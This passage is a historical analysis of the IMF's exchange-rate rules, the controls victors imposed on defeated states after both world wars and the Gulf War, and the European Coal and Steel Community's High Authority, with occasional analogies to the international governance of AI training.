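Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), each member had a par value, the official rate of its currency in gold or US dollars. Members had to keep everyday currency trading on their territory within 1% of that rate. Only the member itself could propose a new par value. It had to consult the Fund first, and the change had to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles never defined. The Fund's power to resist a change depended on the sum of all changes since the initial par value.

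| Total change from the initial par value | The Fund's power |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | It could not object |
| Above 10% and up to 20% | It could object, but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked |
| Above 20% | It could object and take longer to decide |

Increases and decreases both counted toward the total, so a member that raised its currency by 6% and then lowered it by 6% had used 12% and was in the second bracket.

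Even when a member proposed an exchange rate change large enough to need the Fund's approval, the Fund had to approve it if satisfied that the change was necessary to correct a fundamental disequilibrium. In that case, the Fund could not object because of the member's "domestic social or political policies".

If a member with an initial par value of $1.00 proposed to devalue to 70 cents, the total change would be 30%, so the Fund could take more than three days to decide. Its directors would have to agree if they thought that the country's payments were badly out of balance and that a cut of this size was needed to correct them, even if they blamed the deficit on welfare spending they considered reckless. If they thought 85 cents would be enough, they could object. The member could then propose 85 cents, keep its old rate or devalue to 70 cents anyway. If it had asked for only 92 cents at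 first, the directors would have had no say. But it could not reach 70 cents by small steps without permission, because each step would count towards the total.

A member that devalued despite the Fund's objection lost access to the Fund's credit unless the Fund decided otherwise. If the disagreement lasted beyond a "reasonable period", the Board of Governors, on which every member had a seat, could expel the member. Expulsion required the support of a majority of the governors, who together had to hold a majority of the total votes.

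A member's votes depended mainly on its quota, the amount it subscribed to the Fund. Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of quota, so the United States, with a quota of $2,750 million, had 27,750 votes, and Panama, with $500,000, had 255. Most decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could not block a ruling by itself, even on the dollar. It could block any amendment of the Articles, because amendments needed four-fifths of the votes and it held more than a fifth.

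Governments protected some rights from ordinary amendment. Every member had to accept any change to the right to withdraw, the rule that a member's quota could not change without its consent, or the rule that only a member could propose a new par value for its currency.

Executive directors, whom governments appointed or elected, made day-to-day decisions. The Managing Director and staff owed their duty "entirely to the Fund", but the Managing Director voted only to break a tie. Governments therefore mostly pooled decisions on par values rather than delegating them.

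### What members did

| Member and date | Change | What the rules required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, January 1948 | 119 to 214 francs per dollar, plus a floating rate for half of export earnings in dollars and other convertible currencies | The Fund's agreement | The Fund refused, and France went ahead |
| Britain, September 1949 | $4.03 to $2.80 per pound (30.5%) | Agreement, with more than 72 hours to decide | The Fund agreed within about a day |
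| Canada, September 1950 | Par value abandoned for a floating rate | A new par value | No approval and no penalty |
| Germany, March 1961 | 4.20 to 4.00 marks per dollar | Consultation only | The Fund could not object |
| Britain, November 1967 | $2.80 to $2.40 per pound (14.3%) | Agreement, with more than 72 hours to decide | The Fund agreed within about a day |
| Germany, September 1969 | Four weeks of floating, then 3.66 marks per dollar | A new par value at once | No penalty for the float |

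France was the first to test the rules, by devaluing the franc. Cripps, the British Chancellor, told Parliament that the French finance minister, René Mayer, had informed him of the plan about ten days beforehand (Hansard (1948)). Minutes of the National Advisory Council (1948), the American government's committee on international finance, show that the Fund objected to letting French exporters sell half of their dollars at a market rate, not to the devaluation itself.

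The U.S. State Department's *Multiple French Franc Rate Stirs UK and Fund* explains that if the market rate was 340 francs per dollar, an exporter to America would receive an average of 277, while the official rate was 214. British officials feared the competition, and some people expected traders to ship British goods through France to profit from the difference.

Directors with about 20% of the voting power would have sided with France in a vote. The National Advisory Council told the American director to vote against the export rate but accept the rest of the French plan. Mayer's government refused every compromise, and a French spokesperson told reporters that the Fund's statutes were "very supple on that point", as the Wanganui Chronicle's *France To Devalue The Franc Irrespective Of British And Monetary Fund Opposition* (1948) reported.

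The Fund cut France off from credit but did not expel it. France had already drawn $125 million, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *International Fund Refuses Approval* (1948), and it did not regain access until 1954. The penalty had little effect on France because Marshall Plan aid from the United States began in the spring of 1948, and in April the Fund told recipients to ask for dollars only in exceptional cases.

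Britain followed the formal procedure more carefully in 1949 but gave the Fund hardly any time. On 7 September, Cripps told American and Canadian ministers in confidence that Britain would devalue on the 18th (*Statement Made by the Chancellor of the Exchequer*, 1949). He acknowledged that a large devaluation required at least 72 hours' notice to the Fund but said that Britain could not comply, because a leak would drain its reserves. He intended to tell the Managing Director, Camille Gutt, personally before the announcement. On the 17th the prime minister, Clement Attlee, gave the Irish government the new rate as a settled fact (*Documents on Irish Foreign Policy*). Cripps later told Parliament that he had given "as long a notice as possible" (Hansard, 1949).

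The IMF's *Press Release No. 91* (1949) records that Britain proposed the 1949 devaluation of the pound and the Fund concurred. The Fund had wanted a devaluation for months. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* therefore goes too far when it describes the change as a unilateral devaluation that went unpunished and taught other countries that they could break the rules. But Naef (2022), in *The 1949 Devaluation*, finds that a run on the pound forced the decision, which remained Britain's own. British gold and dollar reserves had fallen by more than 40% since January. By Naef's count, nineteen countries followed Britain. Canada devalued its dollar by 9.1%, just within the 10% change to which the Fund could not object.

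A year later Canada gave up its new par value and let its dollar float, which the Articles did not permit. Investors who expected the Canadian dollar to rise had brought in about a billion Canadian dollars during 1950, mostly in the third quarter, and the government said it could not tell what rate would stop them. The Fund's directors concluded that they could call a member's reasons persuasive but could not approve the action, and they asked Canada to return to a par value as soon as circumstances allowed. Canada did not do so until May 1962. By 1951 the currencies of France and Peru were also trading at rates other than their agreed par values, and Italy and Thailand had never agreed on par values.

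Germany, unlike Britain, had a persistent surplus and a currency that was too cheap. It raised the mark's par value in 1961, but by an amount within the 10% that the Fund could not object to. At a conference in Bonn in November 1968, the United States, Britain and France pressed Germany to raise the mark again. Germany refused, and since only Germany could propose a change, the Fund had nothing to vote on. After an election in September 1969, Germany let the mark float for four weeks and then raised its par value by 9.3%.

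Britain's devaluation of sterling in 1967 also came late. Harold Wilson's government defended the rate of $2.80 for three years, partly with money borrowed from the Fund, before another run on the pound forced it to devalue. The founders had given the Fund the power to stop governments devaluing too readily, but by the 1960s the larger members were more inclined to keep old rates for too long, and the Fund could only advise them.

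### 15 August 1971

Under Article IV, a member that freely bought and sold gold for other governments at the official price did not have to keep currency trading within the 1% margin. The United States met its obligation this way, so other countries kept their currencies in line with the dollar. By 1971, foreign governments and central banks held far more dollars than the American gold stock could cover.

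President Richard Nixon and a small group of advisers met at Camp David on the weekend of 14 August. They consulted neither the Fund nor any foreign government. On Sunday evening Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop selling gold to other governments. He also imposed a 10% surcharge on imports, to press other countries to raise the value of their currencies, and froze American prices and wages for 90 days. Shortly before Nixon spoke, Treasury Secretary John Connally called the Fund's Managing Director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, to his office, where Schweitzer learned the details from the broadcast.

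The United States now neither sold gold nor kept the dollar within 1% of its par value, so it was no longer meeting its obligations under Article IV. The Fund did not declare it ineligible for credit, and expelling it would have removed the Fund's largest contributor. In December 1971 the main industrial countries agreed on new rates, with margins of 2.25% that the Articles did not allow. That arrangement collapsed in March 1973, and the major currencies have floated against one another since.

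In April 1978, an amendment replaced Article IV and brought the law into line with practice. Under the current *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, a member may choose its own exchange arrangement without the Fund's agreement and only has to notify the Fund of it. The Fund exercises "firm surveillance" over members' exchange rate policies. A schedule to the Articles sets out the old system, which members could bring back with 85% of the votes. The United States holds more than 15%, so it could block that change.

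### Members that borrow and members that do not

Losing access to IMF credit matters only to a government that may need it. The 1945 Articles were fairly generous to borrowers. A member was "entitled" to buy another currency, normally up to 25% of its quota in a year, if it stated that it needed the money for payments consistent with the Articles. The American directors never accepted that this made access automatic. In 1952 the IMF's directors adopted a decision on the use of the Fund's resources, which is included as an appendix to the IMF's *Annual Report 1952* (1952). The decision led to the system now called conditionality, in which a government promises policy changes, such as a smaller budget deficit, and may lose later instalments if it misses its targets.

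Conditionality let the Fund judge a member's domestic policies when the member asked to borrow, although Article IV had barred it from judging them when a member asked to devalue. Borrowing also changed how many votes a country had when the directors decided whether to relax the lending limits: it lost one vote for every $400,000 it had borrowed and gained one for every $400,000 of its currency that others had borrowed.

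Even among borrowers, the Fund's treatment of a country depended on its standing. During the Suez Crisis of 1956, the American government withheld its support for British borrowing until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt. Britain then drew $561 million. After devaluing the pound in 1967, Britain received a $1.4 billion credit on lighter terms than poorer countries usually got. The poorer countries' directors protested, and in 1968 the Fund adopted rules for more uniform treatment.

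The Articles contained one serious sanction against a country with a large surplus. If demand for a currency threatened the Fund's ability to supply it, the Fund had to declare the currency scarce, and other members could then restrict payments in it. Everyone understood that this meant the dollar, and Pressnell considers the clause a powerful incentive for other countries to accept the Fund. But the clause depended on the Fund's own stock of a currency rather than on a worldwide shortage. In the late 1940s most of Europe was desperately short of dollars, but the Fund lent so little that its own supply held out, and it never declared any currency scarce.

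The World Bank has even less authority than the Fund over countries that do not borrow from it. It lends for reconstruction and development and can refuse a loan or attach conditions to one, but it has no rule like the Fund's Article IV, which members must obey whether or not they borrow. The Bank's articles, reprinted with the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, open it only to members of the Fund and set its initial authorised capital at $10 billion, divided into 100,000 shares. Each member has 250 votes plus one per share, which in 1945 gave the United States far more votes than any other member.

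### Did the rules matter without penalties?

A defender of the Fund would point out that the competitive devaluations of the 1930s never came back. Sterling stayed at $2.80 for eighteen years. Governments that changed a par value nearly always proposed the change to the Fund, and those that floated their currencies promised to return to a par value. In 1949, when members could easily have devalued without coordination, thirteen agreed new par values with the Fund, according to the IMF's *Annual Report 1950* (1950). A speaker presenting the Fund's work to a United Nations committee said that the Fund's constant contact with members and its advice to them probably mattered much more than its published decisions.

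It is hard to separate the effect of the IMF's rules from what governments wanted anyway. The Fund's directors wrote in 1951 that stable exchange rates were "virtually the invariable objective of all countries at all times". Capital controls made fixed rates easier to hold, and American aid paid for many of the deficits. Pressnell finds that the Fund stopped playing its expected role for almost nine years after 1947, and Western European currencies did not become convertible for foreign holders until the end of 1958. The par value system therefore operated for only about twelve years in roughly the way its founders had planned.

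The rules probably had the most influence when a government was undecided, because they gave it a respectable reason to hold its exchange rate and a procedure for changing it. They did not stop France in 1948 or the United States in 1971, once their governments had decided that the rule was too burdensome to keep.

### The Fund and the six powers

The Fund's authority over exchange rates was a permission requirement, much like the one MacAskill proposes for large training runs. It had no sole right to an activity, because governments kept the right to issue and manage their own currencies. The Fund had to grant permission whenever a change was justified. An AI project with the same duty would have to approve any training run that met its criteria, so the criteria would matter more than the vote on each run.

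Non-members had no obligations to the Fund. Members promised not to deal with them in ways that would undermine the Articles of Agreement, but the Soviet Union, which had attended the Bretton Woods conference, stayed out and suffered little for it.

On paper, the Fund could refuse an American or British proposal to devalue by majority vote, whereas both countries had a veto in the Security Council. Members were more cautious about a general change in all par values, which required the approval of every member with at least a tenth of the quotas and let any other member opt out within 72 hours. In practice, the Fund never tried to enforce a ruling against the United States.

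Members had to report their gold holdings, trade, payments and exchange controls. The Fund had no right to inspect their books, and members did not have to disclose the affairs of individuals or companies. An AI project could not work with that exemption, because it would need to know what particular companies were training. The Fund did enforce the reporting duty against Czechoslovakia, a small Communist state with few allies among the voting members. Czechoslovakia changed its par value without consultation in 1953 and refused to supply data, and at the end of 1954 it became the only member the Fund has ever forced out.

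The Fund could enforce its rules only by withholding credit or ending a country's membership. These threats had little effect on a government that had other sources of money or that the Fund needed to keep as a member.

Leaving the Fund was easier than leaving the League or Keynes's Union, which would have required a year's notice. A member could withdraw from the Fund by letter, effective the day the letter arrived. Poland left in 1950 and Cuba in 1964. The United States did not need to leave in 1971, because it could remain a member without obeying the rule.

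## Authority imposed on defeated states

Defeated states seldom have the freedom that the United States had in 1971, when it broke the International Monetary Fund's rules and remained a member. After both world wars and the Gulf War of 1991, the victors took powers from the losers that hardly any government has given up voluntarily, such as the right to refuse inspectors, to decide the size of its army or, for Germany in 1945, to govern at all. The victors kept most of this authority for themselves instead of giving it to an international institution, and most of the controls ended within fifteen years.

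### Germany's disarmament after 1918

Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles under threat of Allied invasion and with the naval blockade still in force, according to *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* (1919) from German History in Documents and Images. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers, dissolved the General Staff and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. The victors accepted no such limits, although the treaty described Germany's disarmament as a step towards general disarmament.

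Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control supervised Germany's disarmament on land, at sea and in the air. Their officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wanted. Germany had to hand over documents, destroy the weapons itself and pay all the costs. The commissions' upkeep alone cost it nearly 29 million gold marks, according to the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*.

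Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. The military commission at first decided by majority, and France had four of its nine votes. In 1923 the Allies changed the rule to unanimity, which let British officers block French proposals, and the work slowed considerably.

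Germany evaded the controls, and inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels in a single factory in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they exposed. General Hans von Seeckt kept planning for a larger army and trained the permitted soldiers to lead it. The most useful evasions took place abroad, where the inspectors had no rights. The German army tested tanks and trained pilots in the Soviet Union, and submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. A ban on training advanced AI would have the same gap if one capable state stayed outside it.

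The threat to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, did more to disarm Germany than the occupation itself. Disarmament sped up after the Allies made the threat in 1921. When France and Belgium occupied the region in January 1923 over missed reparations, German passive resistance stopped most inspections for almost two years. A general inspection afterwards found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms, and by then Britain wanted reconciliation more than full compliance. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported secret German arms production in the Soviet Union, but the Allies still agreed within days to withdraw their inspection commission.

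Tanner doubts that these evasions were responsible for Hitler's army. Even if Germany had mobilised every illegally trained man, it could not have matched the French forces already in service, and it had no heavy weapons. Secret research and design work probably mattered more. The controls kept Germany weak for over a decade, then collapsed in the 1930s when it rearmed openly and nobody was prepared to stop it.

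The victors also created a Reparation Commission to decide how much Germany owed and how it should pay. Under the *Treaty of Versailles* (1919), the commission could examine the German tax system to check that taxes were proportionately at least as heavy as in the countries it represented. In 1921 it set the total at 132 billion gold marks. Around the start of 1923 it found Germany in default on timber and coal, over Britain's objection, and France and Belgium used the finding to justify occupying the Ruhr. Germany probably paid about 20 billion marks in total. Governments ended the commission's role in 1930 and abandoned nearly all further payments in 1932.

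### The Saar and Danzig

An international body governed the Saar, a coal-mining region on the French border. France received the mines, and the League Council appointed a Governing Commission of five: one French citizen, one Saar inhabitant who was not French, and three people from countries other than France and Germany. The commission had all the powers that the German, Prussian and Bavarian governments had held there. It decided by majority, could dismiss officials, and ruled on disputes about the meaning of its own mandate. The inhabitants elected an advisory assembly but could not remove the commissioners.

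The Treaty of Versailles set a vote in the Saar after fifteen years of League rule. About 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers kept order during the vote, a small version of the international force that France had failed to get in 1919. In January 1935, over 90% of voters chose to return to Germany, which Hitler already ruled, and less than 9% chose to stay under the League.

Danzig, a mostly German port that Poland needed for access to the sea, became a Free City under League protection. The League had much less authority there. It guaranteed the constitution, and its High Commissioner gave the first ruling in disputes between the city and Poland, which ran Danzig's foreign relations. After the Nazis won the city's election in 1933, the High Commissioner could protest against breaches of the constitution but had no police or troops to stop them. Germany annexed Danzig on 1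 September 1939.

### Supreme authority in Germany and Japan

The Allies fought on in 1945 until no German government remained. On 5 June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed "supreme authority" over the country, including all the powers of its central, regional and local governments. Their declaration subjected Germany to any requirements they might "now or hereafter" impose (*Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany*, 1945, reproduced by CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg). No other transfer of authority in the twentieth century went much further, but this one went to four governments rather than to the United Nations, whose Charter they were about to sign.

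Each commander ruled his own zone, and an Allied Control Council of the four commanders decided matters affecting Germany as a whole. The four governments had unlimited legal power over the country, but the Council had to be unanimous, as the League had, and this led to a similar paralysis. The Council abolished the state of Prussia in 1947, but it could not set up the central German departments that the Allies had agreed on at Potsdam, because France objected. It stopped governing after the Soviet representative walked out in March 1948.

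Japan kept its emperor and government, both subject to General Douglas MacArthur as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. The eleven-state Far Eastern Commission could set occupation policy, but the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China each had a veto, and the United States could issue interim orders while the commission deliberated. In practice, the Americans ran Japan. MacArthur's staff drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946, including Article 9, which renounces war.

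The peace treaty that ended the occupation in 1952 put no limits on Japanese arms. Tanner treats Japan as a case in which a country's own constitutional restraint replaced controls by the victors. Calling the restraint Japan's own is generous, because foreign officers wrote the clause, Article 9. Still, Japanese governments reinterpreted it to allow armed forces for self-defence but left its text unchanged for more than 75 years, long after anyone could have forced them to keep it.

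The United Nations Charter kept the new organisation from interfering with the victors' authority over defeated states. Under Article 107, nothing in the Charter prevents action that the victors take against a wartime enemy as a result of the war. Article 53 allows regional measures against former enemies without the Security Council's approval. In 1948 the Soviet Union used Article 107 to argue that the Council had no authority over its blockade of Berlin. In 1995 the General Assembly called these clauses obsolete, but they are still in the Charter.

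### The Ruhr Authority as a bargaining chip

France wanted international ownership of the Ruhr's mines and steelworks. Britain and the United States refused, and in April 1949 the three countries, along with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, agreed on a weaker International Authority for the Ruhr. Under the treaty (CVCE, *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr*, 1949), the Authority decided how much coal, coke and steel Germany had to make available for export and how much it could keep, taking Germany's essential needs into account. It could also order an end to freight rates, prices or tariffs that discriminated against foreign buyers, question witnesses, and examine records and plants.

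| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, Germany | 3 each |
| Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | 1 each |
| Needed for most decisions | 8 of 15 |

At first a British officer represented Germany and cast its three votes. After Germany took over its votes, the United States, Britain and France could still outvote it with their combined nine. If Germany disobeyed, the other six governments could declare it in default by a majority of their own twelve votes. Germany could argue its case but could not vote on the default, and it had no right to leave.

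Many Germans saw the Authority as a form of occupation, and as a way for France to exploit the Ruhr while competing German factories were being dismantled. In November 1949 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer agreed to join in return for concessions that included less dismantling of German industry. Kurt Schumacher, the Social Democratic leader, called him "Chancellor of the Allies" in parliament. To address the inequality, Adenauer proposed extending the Authority to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coalfields, so that all four countries would be under the same control.

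CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* says the Authority was losing its usefulness by 1950 because coal was less scarce, its work overlapped with that of the occupation's High Commission, and the Americans and British dominated it. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, promised the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that it would be dissolved once a common market in coal and steel existed, and it closed in 1952. France gave up control it could not have kept for long, and West Germany accepted shared control partly because that was better than the control already imposed on it.

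This was a real bargain, but Germany entered it under occupation. A comparable bargain over AI would need one state to have already imposed a control that another badly wants lifted. Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips are the nearest equivalent. A government could offer to relax them in exchange for joint supervision. However, a country that cannot buy the best chips still has far more choice than Germany had in 1949.

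### Iraq under Resolution 687

On 3 April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council voted 12 to 1, with two abstentions, to set the terms of a formal ceasefire. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with nuclear weapons. Iraq's ambassador called it "a very bad resolution", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, but Iraq accepted it three days after the vote.

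A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear program. Inspectors could choose sites that Iraq had not declared, question anyone and remove documents. As the Washington Institute points out, the Council set broad guidelines and otherwise let UNSCOM work as it saw fit. This was an unusual degree of delegation, though the United States had great influence. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the nuclear team, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that American intelligence guided many early inspections and that some inspectors came from the American intelligence community.

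Iraq's first declarations were mostly false or incomplete. The table draws on Kelley and on a United Nations chronology.

| Programme | First declaration, 1991 | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Only activities the IAEA already knew about | Tonnes of undeclared material, secret enrichment work and plans for a bomb |
| Biological | None | A programme to make weapons, admitted in July 1995, and finished weapons, admitted that August |
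| Chemical | Some weapons and materials | More weapons, and production of the nerve agent VX |
| Missiles | 53 | Another 89, admitted in March 1992 |

Baute (2004) acknowledges in *Timeline Iraq* that the IAEA's ordinary safeguards had missed Iraq's nuclear programme for about a decade. Even with their new powers, inspectors struggled to get access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team chased lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraq held another team in a car park for four days because the team refused to return documents about the bomb programme. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the Council threatened action.

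Some of the inspectors' biggest discoveries depended on luck. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then blamed him for concealing the programmes and led inspectors to a large collection of documents on a chicken farm.

By the IAEA's count, the nuclear teams had carried out about 500 site inspections and supervised the destruction of over 50,000 square metres of factory floor by late 1997. UNSCOM had destroyed large stocks of chemical agents and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes were gone but that important questions remained.

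Iraq had one strong reason to cooperate. Under the ceasefire terms, the ban on buying its exports would end once the Security Council agreed that it had disarmed. But any permanent member could veto that decision, and in March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. If Iraq expected sanctions to continue either way, it had little to gain from being honest about its weapons. In defense of the American position, Iraq had already lied for six years before Albright spoke.

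The inspectors withdrew on 16 December 1998, expecting the American and British bombing that began that day, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. They returned in November 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. Intrusive inspection had largely disarmed Iraq, but the inspectors could not prove that nothing was left to find, and the United States, the most powerful member of the Council, did not trust the process.

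Iraq under these inspections probably came closer to meeting the six powers test than any other country that had kept its own government. It could not legally refuse a visit or leave the arrangement, and the Council backed its orders with sanctions and the threat of force. The resolution also put Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material under the IAEA's exclusive control. These terms applied to one defeated state, and the five permanent members could veto any attempt by the Council to impose similar terms on them.

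### Did the victors bind themselves?

The political scientist John Ikenberry makes the best-known argument that victors also give up power. In *After Victory*, he argues that a state that wins a great war and knows its lead will shrink does better to offer weaker states a deal than to dominate them, because they would resist and its advantages would fade along with its strength. Under the deal, the leading state accepts rules and institutions that limit how it can use its power, and weaker states accept the order it prefers. Because institutions are hard to dismantle, the order can outlast the lead. Ikenberry expects this to work best when the leading state is far ahead, which gives it more to offer and the others more to fear, and when the states involved are democracies, whose promises are easier to believe.

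In 1945 the United States could have left Western Europe to itself or simply given it orders. The argument explains why it did neither, which conquest alone does not explain.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's work on restraint but doubts that these institutions effectively limit a dominant state. The American veto in the Security Council, the country's large vote in the Fund and ability to leave it easily, and its conduct in 1971 all support his doubt.

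Ikenberry's defenders can answer that a state may bind itself through habit, consultation and the consequences of disappointing its allies, without agreeing to obey a vote. At least one victor also accepted a legal limit. In 1954, to win French agreement to West German rearmament, Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the European mainland and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of its treaty partners. The promise had an exception for an acute emergency overseas. Victors did bind themselves, but much more loosely than they bound the losers, and they usually kept some means of releasing themselves.

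### Which imposed controls lasted

| Control | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Control commissions in Germany | 1920–1927 | Allies withdrew them for the sake of better relations |
| Reparation Commission | 1920–1930 | New payment agreement replaced it |
| League government of the Saar | 1920–1935 | Planned vote |
| League protection of Danzig | 1920–1939 | German annexation |
| Allied Control Council | 1945–1948 | Soviet walkout |
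| Occupation of Japan | 1945–1952 | Peace treaty |
| Ruhr Authority | 1949–1952 | Coal and Steel Community replaced it |
| Arms limits on Finland | 1947–1990 | Finland freed itself as the Cold War ended |
| Arms controls on West Germany | 1955–1986 | Allies lifted them |
| Weapons inspections in Iraq | 1991–1998, 2002–2003 | Bombing, then invasion |
| Compensation payments by Iraq | 1991–2022 | Iraq paid in full |

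The controls that took the most authority from defeated states tended to be short-lived. They needed troops, inspectors or administrators year after year, and the victors soon disagreed about their purpose or wanted the defeated state as an ally. Britain lost interest in enforcing Versailles while France still feared Germany. After 1945 the Soviet Union and the Western powers each wanted a Germany on its side.

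West Germany's arms controls lasted three decades because they were less demanding and the country gained from accepting them. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and accepted limits on some other arms, and in return it regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO. The agency that checked its forces also had the right to check those of its allies on the European mainland, so the supervision was less humiliating than inspection by foreign officers had been in the 1920s. Finland had a different reason to be careful, because it bordered the Soviet Union, but it still reinterpreted its peace treaty to buy missiles that the text prohibited.

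Iraq's compensation payments lasted because the UN took a share of the country's oil revenue, which is far easier to count than hidden weapons, and because Iraqi governments after 2003 wanted to clear the debt. The payments totaled $52.4 billion.

An exclusive AI project would need the intrusive powers that victors found hardest to maintain, and would need them for as long as the technology remained dangerous. Victors held such powers only over states they had defeated or occupied. An AI disaster could kill a great many people and still leave the American and Chinese governments, with their armies and nuclear weapons, as able to refuse inspectors as before.

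## The European Coal and Steel Community: an executive independent of governments

On 18 April 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in Paris creating the European Coal and Steel Community. It gave nine officials the power to tax, inspect and fine coal and steel firms in all six countries. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, had drafted the plan, which Robert Schuman announced in May 1950. The Community is the strongest case of states giving up authority by agreement after a crisis, although West Germany, still under partial occupation, consented less freely than the other five.

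### The High Authority

The High Authority had nine members and started work in August 1952 with Monnet as president. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, text from CVCE), the six governments jointly chose eight members for six-year terms, and those eight elected the ninth. At most two could come from the same country. Members could not seek or accept instructions from any government, and each government promised not to try to influence them. The treaty made this independence a legal duty but did not require an oath. Members also could not hold any interest in the coal and steel business during their term or for three years afterwards.

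The Authority could pass a measure with five votes, even if every French and German member opposed it. Without needing ratification, it could issue "decisions", which were binding in every detail, and "recommendations", which bound a government or firm to an aim but let it choose the means.

| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Council of Ministers' role | Maximum penalty for a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
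| Levy | Tax output at up to 1% of its average value | Two-thirds vote for a higher rate | 5% surcharge per quarter of delay |
| Information | Demand data and check it | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each further day |
| Prices | Set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Consultation | Twice the value of the irregular sales |
| Cartels | Forbid or authorise agreements between firms | None | Usually twice the turnover on the products concerned |
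| Mergers | Approve them in advance and break up illegal ones | None in most cases | 15% of the value of the assets |
| Slump | Set production quotas | Majority approval | Value of the excess output |
| Shortage | Ration coal and steel | Unanimous decision on priorities | Twice the value of goods withheld or diverted |

The levy gave the Authority an income that no government could withhold, whereas the League had depended on its members' contributions. Hooghe and colleagues found two secretariats that made final decisions, and the Authority was one of them.

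The founders wrote the emergency powers with the shortages of the 1940s in mind. If ministers could not agree on how to ration scarce coal, the Authority would divide it among the countries itself. In a slump, however, it needed the ministers' approval to limit output. The Authority therefore had less power to act alone in the next emergency, which was a glut.

The Authority's remit was also narrow. The treaty did not affect the ownership of mines and steelworks, and governments kept most of their control over wages and over trade with other countries.

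### Ministers, parliamentarians and judges

Monnet had wanted a planning body with far fewer checks on it. The Dutch feared such a body would be too independent and insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it (Alter and Steinberg, 2007, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*).

Each government sent one minister to the Council. When the Authority needed the Council's approval, it normally had to win four of the six votes, including that of France or Germany, the only members that each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. A proposal could also pass on a three-three tie if France and Germany both supported it and the Authority insisted after a second reading. France and Germany could therefore block any proposal together, but neither could do so alone. This was a much weaker power than that of a permanent member of the UN Security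 Council, which can block a decision with its own vote.

An Assembly of 78 national parliamentarians could force the whole Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote. Governments could neither dismiss the Authority nor recall a member they had appointed. Only the Community's Court of Justice could remove an individual member, for misconduct or for no longer being fit to serve.

The Court's seven judges heard appeals from governments, the Council and firms. They could annul a decision that broke the treaty or went beyond the Authority's powers, but in most cases they could not review its assessment of the economic facts. In *Acciaierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi v High Authority* (1957), which concerned a fine on a steel firm, the Court ruled that it could reduce an excessive fine as well as cancel it.

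### How a decision reached a steel firm

In 1967 the High Authority merged into what is now the European Commission, which took over its powers. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 16 November 1983* (1983) shows how the Commission applied those powers to a single company.

On 31 October 1980 the Commission introduced production quotas for steel. Three days later it told Thyssen, a German steelmaker, that it could make up to 1,159,701 tonnes of hot-rolled strip in the last quarter of the year. Thyssen replied that the figure was wrong. The Commission found that it had miscalculated, and in December it raised the quota to 1,227,736 tonnes. In the next quarter Thyssen exceeded its quota by 3,851 tonnes. The Commission fined it 75 European currency units (ECU) for each excess tonne, which came to 288,825 ECU, or about £177,000.

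Thyssen challenged the fine before the Court. It argued that the market it was supplying was not in crisis, and that it had only made up for output lost through the Commission's mistake. The Commission answered that the rules gave it no discretion to excuse a firm.

The German parliament did not have to pass a law at any stage, and the German government did not have to agree. If a firm refused to pay, the authorities of its own country had to collect the money after checking only that the Commission's document was genuine. Only the Court of Justice could stop the collection. But the Community had no police or bailiffs, so its power over firms depended on national officials continuing to do their jobs.

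The Community's inspectors had the same powers in each country as that country's tax officials. To check compliance with quotas, the European Commission used a standard set of company records, including casting logs, staffing logs, daily output by shift, and invoices for raw materials, gas and electricity. A steelworks that falsified its output figures would also have had to falsify its electricity bills to match. Inspectors of data centres could use a similar check, since large AI training runs also need a lot of power.

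### Thin results in the 1950s

Alter and Steinberg conclude, with plenty of evidence, that the Community was "mainly a paper tiger". When the common market for coal opened in February 1953, there were no tariffs or quotas in force to remove. The barriers that mattered were subsidies, cheap loans, price controls and railway rates, and governments kept most of those. France kept controlling domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty. Efforts to break up the big German steel groups had ended by 1958.

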